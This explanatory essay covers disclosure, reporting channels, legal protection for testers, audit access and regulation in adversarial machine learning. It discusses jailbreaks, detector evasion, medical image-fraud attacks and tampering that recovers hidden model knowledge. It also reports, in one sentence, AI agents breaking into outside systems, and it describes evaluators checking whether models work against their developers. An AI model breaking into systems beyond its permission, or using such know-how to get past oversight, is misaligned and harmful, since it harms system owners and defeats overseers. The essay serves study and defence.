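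A security researcher who waits three months before publishing a software bug expects it to be fixed by then. If retraining can't remove a model's flaw, the same delay only postpones the problem, unless the company uses the time to add a filter, limit queries or withdraw a feature. Never disclosing the flaw also does harm, because a hospital or bank deciding whether to use the model would not learn about it. A reasonable compromise is to disclose that the flaw exists and how serious it is, but withhold the inputs that exploit it.

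The usual procedure is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the company first and gives it time to respond before going public. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, is a typical example. Its researchers contacted the affected companies and published the method, the scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts. They make the full transcripts, and the names of the models that produced them, available only to the companies and peer reviewers, under confidentiality. They can also supply a cryptographic fingerprint of the restricted files, so that an auditor who later receives the files can check that nobody has changed them.

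The drawback is that other researchers can't run the attacks to check the result. A fingerprint proves that the archive is unchanged, but not that the attacks in it work.

### Where a tester can report a flaw

Notifying the company assumes that it has somewhere to send the report. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities explicitly. What the companies accept depends heavily on the kind of flaw:

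| Kind of flaw | Share that accept reports |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 17% |

These shares can't refer to all 264 companies, because only 168 have any policy. The gap between adversarial examples and jailbreaks is still striking, since researchers can compute both with much the same gradient methods. One likely reason for the gap is that companies can't promise to fix every jailbreak and don't want to keep paying for new ones.

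Reporting a weakness to the companies affected may also achieve little. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and others told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language software, but received few replies. Most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

A flaw that affects many models takes more work to report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and recipients did not by default pass reports on to other affected companies. Someone who finds a jailbreak that transfers to chatbots from five developers therefore has to fill in a different form for each one.

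*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier proposal by Longpre and others, called for standard reports, legal protection for testers and a shared way to distribute their findings. *FLARE-AI* turns part of this into software. A tester fills in one form with six required fields and can send it to several developers and databases at once or download it. Among the 49 experts the team consulted, testers asked for short forms, while the people who receive reports asked for more detail. A common form removes duplicated work, but it can't make companies act on the reports they receive.

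### Legal protection for testers

A tester who attacks a commercial system may break its terms of use, lose their account or face a lawsuit under laws against computer intrusion. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) offers wording for two promises companies could make. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue anyone whose good-faith research follows its disclosure rules, and would treat that research as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the technical promise, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would provide an appeal if it suspended one by mistake.

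Such promises matter less for the white-box part of an attack, because anyone can compute gradients on a published model without querying the company's service. Permission becomes important when the tester tries the result on the deployed system, as the Gmail researchers did with Google's consent. A promise also binds only the company that makes it. Under the proposed wording, if somebody else sued, the company would make known that the research was in good faith, but it could not stop the case.

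Some evidence is illegal to hold, whatever the tester's motive. If a model produces sexual images of children, saving the output to document the flaw may be a crime. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues reviewed, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on this.

### The medical case

In medicine, testing a model, missing a flaw and adding a defence can each harm someone, and often different people. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) attacked medical classifiers for eye photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin. Both white-box and black-box attacks were highly successful. Finlayson and others presented the argument to a wider medical audience in *Science* in 2019.

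The more original part of the work describes a financial motive for attacks. Many American clinics earn a fee for each procedure, and an insurer may want proof of the diagnosis before it pays. If the insurer uses a model to check each skin photograph, a dishonest clinic could alter the picture of a harmless mole so that the model classifies it as cancerous, then charge for removing the mole. A doctor looking at the picture would see nothing unusual.

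This attacker doesn't need to break in, because the clinic takes the photograph and sends it. This weakens the objection by Raff and colleagues that someone inside a hospital's computers could simply change the patient's record. But a dishonest clinic also has easier options, such as sending a photograph of another patient's cancer or billing for an operation it never performed. An adversarial example becomes attractive only once the insurer can catch those tricks, for example by searching for reused photographs.

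The clinic also has to obtain the insurer's model or a close enough substitute, and in experiments on ordinary photographs, attacks built on one model have worked very unevenly on others. An insurer could make the fraud harder without changing the model by requiring cameras that store a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture when they take it, so that any later change to a pixel can be detected. The incident record contains no known case of this fraud, although in the Chinese tax fraud that Raff and colleagues reviewed, criminals deceived an image-recognition system for money by simpler means.

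Later work strengthened the technical claim more than the economic one. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) found medical images significantly more vulnerable than natural images, according to the summary in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025). One suggested reason is that medical images contain complex fine detail, which can make the loss very sensitive to small changes. Another is that the networks were designed for natural images and may be larger than the medical task needs. If the second reason is right, a smaller network built for the task might be more robust.

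The 2019 study also found that simple detectors could reliably pick out the altered medical images. This suggests that detectors could catch a clinic that downloads a standard attack, but it is weaker evidence that they could catch one that knows about the detector. Tramèr and colleagues got past several detectors of altered images by designing attacks for them.

### Who carries the risk

Testing a copy of the model on stored scans does not endanger patients, as long as the scans stay private. Testing the live system might put an altered scan into a patient's record, so a hospital has good reason to insist on testing a copy. A missed flaw costs the insurer money and may lead to a patient having an unnecessary operation.

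A defence that makes a diagnostic model less accurate harms honest patients. Suppose a clinic network submits 10,000 skin photographs, including 10 fraudulent ones worth $2,000 each, and the robust version of the model is 5 percentage points less accurate. The defence saves the insurer at most $20,000 and produces about 500 extra wrong readings, a saving of $40 for each. If those readings guide treatment, the saving comes nowhere near justifying the harm to patients, who have no say in the decision. One answer is to use the most accurate model for diagnosis and a separate, robust model only for checking claims, where a wrong reading delays a payment and a person can review it.

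### What an auditor needs to see

An outside auditor can run white-box attacks only if the developer allows it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should allow it. They distinguish white-box access from *outside-the-box* access, which covers the code, training data, documentation and results of internal tests.

Advocates of white-box audits argue that exact gradients make an audit more efficient, because the auditor doesn't have to use queries to estimate them. They also point out that auditors who see only outputs can't study a model separately from the filters around it, and that fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has only hidden. Finally, they argue that a weak audit may be worse than none, because regulators and the public will trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

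For image classifiers, re-tests of published defences support the case for white-box access. For language models, the evidence has since shifted. Search programs and people can break many defences without gradients, so the best reason for white-box access is no longer to find jailbreaks. A better reason is to find hidden knowledge. In experiments by Che and colleagues, who include Casper, tampering brought back most of the knowledge that one model seemed to have lost. An auditor who could only type prompts would have missed nearly all of it.

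*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the more modest demand, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaving open when auditors need more. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, examine what the system does in practice, and carry fewer of the risks of deeper access. The two positions are compatible and differ mainly on how much access is enough.

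Developers' main worry is theft. A leaked model costs the company its investment and gives every attacker white-box access. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Auditors could run their own programs on the model through an interface that never lets them copy the parameters. The designers of such an interface would have to be careful, since some intermediate results can be enough to reconstruct the parameters.
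- Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and submit them for the company to run on the real one.
- Auditors could work on the company's premises, as the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.
- Contracts and professional rules could punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

They add that a company's own staff may be the greater danger, because competitors regularly recruit them. This is a fair point about know-how, but each additional person with access still adds some risk. Three of the team worked at Apollo Research, which performs such audits, so they had relevant experience and a professional interest in the answer.

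### What the embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026, after AI agents at both companies had broken into outside systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. Negotiations over the details were difficult. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, describes fears that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. It says that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

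By late November the terms for six engagements were known, at least in outline:

| Evaluator and company | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see them | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
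| METR at OpenAI | Outputs of saved versions of a model, and records of its training and monitoring | One large training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, some staff | Four months; OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or trade secrets |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
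| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic is the widest. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. However, METR isn't allowed to see the architecture, which a white-box attacker knows by definition. It could still get gradients if Anthropic's internal tools computed them, but the published terms don't make clear whether they do.

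ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a promise of access to OpenAI's source code and *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, as each evaluation requires. The detailed terms are narrower. The agreement with METR, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, covers "sampling relevant checkpoints". Sampling means generating answers, which an auditor can do with black-box access. Of the four engagements, only Goodfire's clearly involves looking inside a model.

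Critics say this falls short of the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

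These engagements mostly examine whether a model works against its developer, rather than whether an outsider can fool it. For that purpose, training records and conversations with staff may be more useful than gradients. The engagements still go beyond what Casper and colleagues found in early 2024, when every known outside audit of a leading model had relied on black-box access and limited documentation.

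### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. It requires *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or in certain safety-critical products, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

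The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, and it doesn't specify whether the tester should have white-box access. It also requires both accuracy and robustness, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy as it raises robustness. A maker could plausibly comply by protecting the system around the model, as Google did with a secret key, while leaving the model itself easy to fool for anyone with its parameters.

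The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that amendments moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act also requires serious incidents to be reported (Article 73). An adversarial example found in a laboratory has harmed nobody, so in Longpre and colleagues' terms it is a flaw and not yet an incident. A separate EU code of practice calls on developers of the most capable general models to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice and propose a classification of access levels to fill the gap. Until regulators adopt something similar, developers could probably claim that most of the arrangements in the table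 above are appropriate.

In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have held up best against adversarial examples, but says that all three reduce accuracy and require more computation. A company can use the taxonomy to choose a test, but can't cite it as proof that its model is safe.

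### Attacks as self-protection

People sometimes attack a model to protect themselves. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, regard attacks as neutral tools whose effects depend on who uses them and why. One of their examples is evading face recognition run by an oppressive government. Another is a method by Salman and others that adds a faint pattern to a photograph before its owner posts it online. The pattern disrupts diffusion models, so edits made with them look unrealistic.

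The technique and its weaknesses are the same as in any other white-box attack. The owner has to guess which model someone will use, so the protection depends on the attack transferring to that model. The owner also has only one attempt, so a photograph posted today has to withstand every editing program that appears later, including programs whose makers have studied the protective pattern and learned to remove it. The person misusing the picture moves second, which is usually an advantage in the contest between attack and defence.

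Al-Maliki and colleagues also say that adversarial attacks have posed little threat to complex real systems outside the laboratory. If that is right, it limits their own proposal, because attacks too unreliable for criminals would also be too unreliable for dissidents. A dissident may have far more to lose from a single failure, and a system that recognises their face in just one video frame out of a hundred has still found them.

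The same method can serve good and bad causes. A printed pattern that hides a protester from a police camera would hide a wanted murderer equally well. Al-Maliki and colleagues would count a use as socially good only if it creates no new kind of harm. A published pattern can hardly meet that condition, since its inventor cannot control who wears it.
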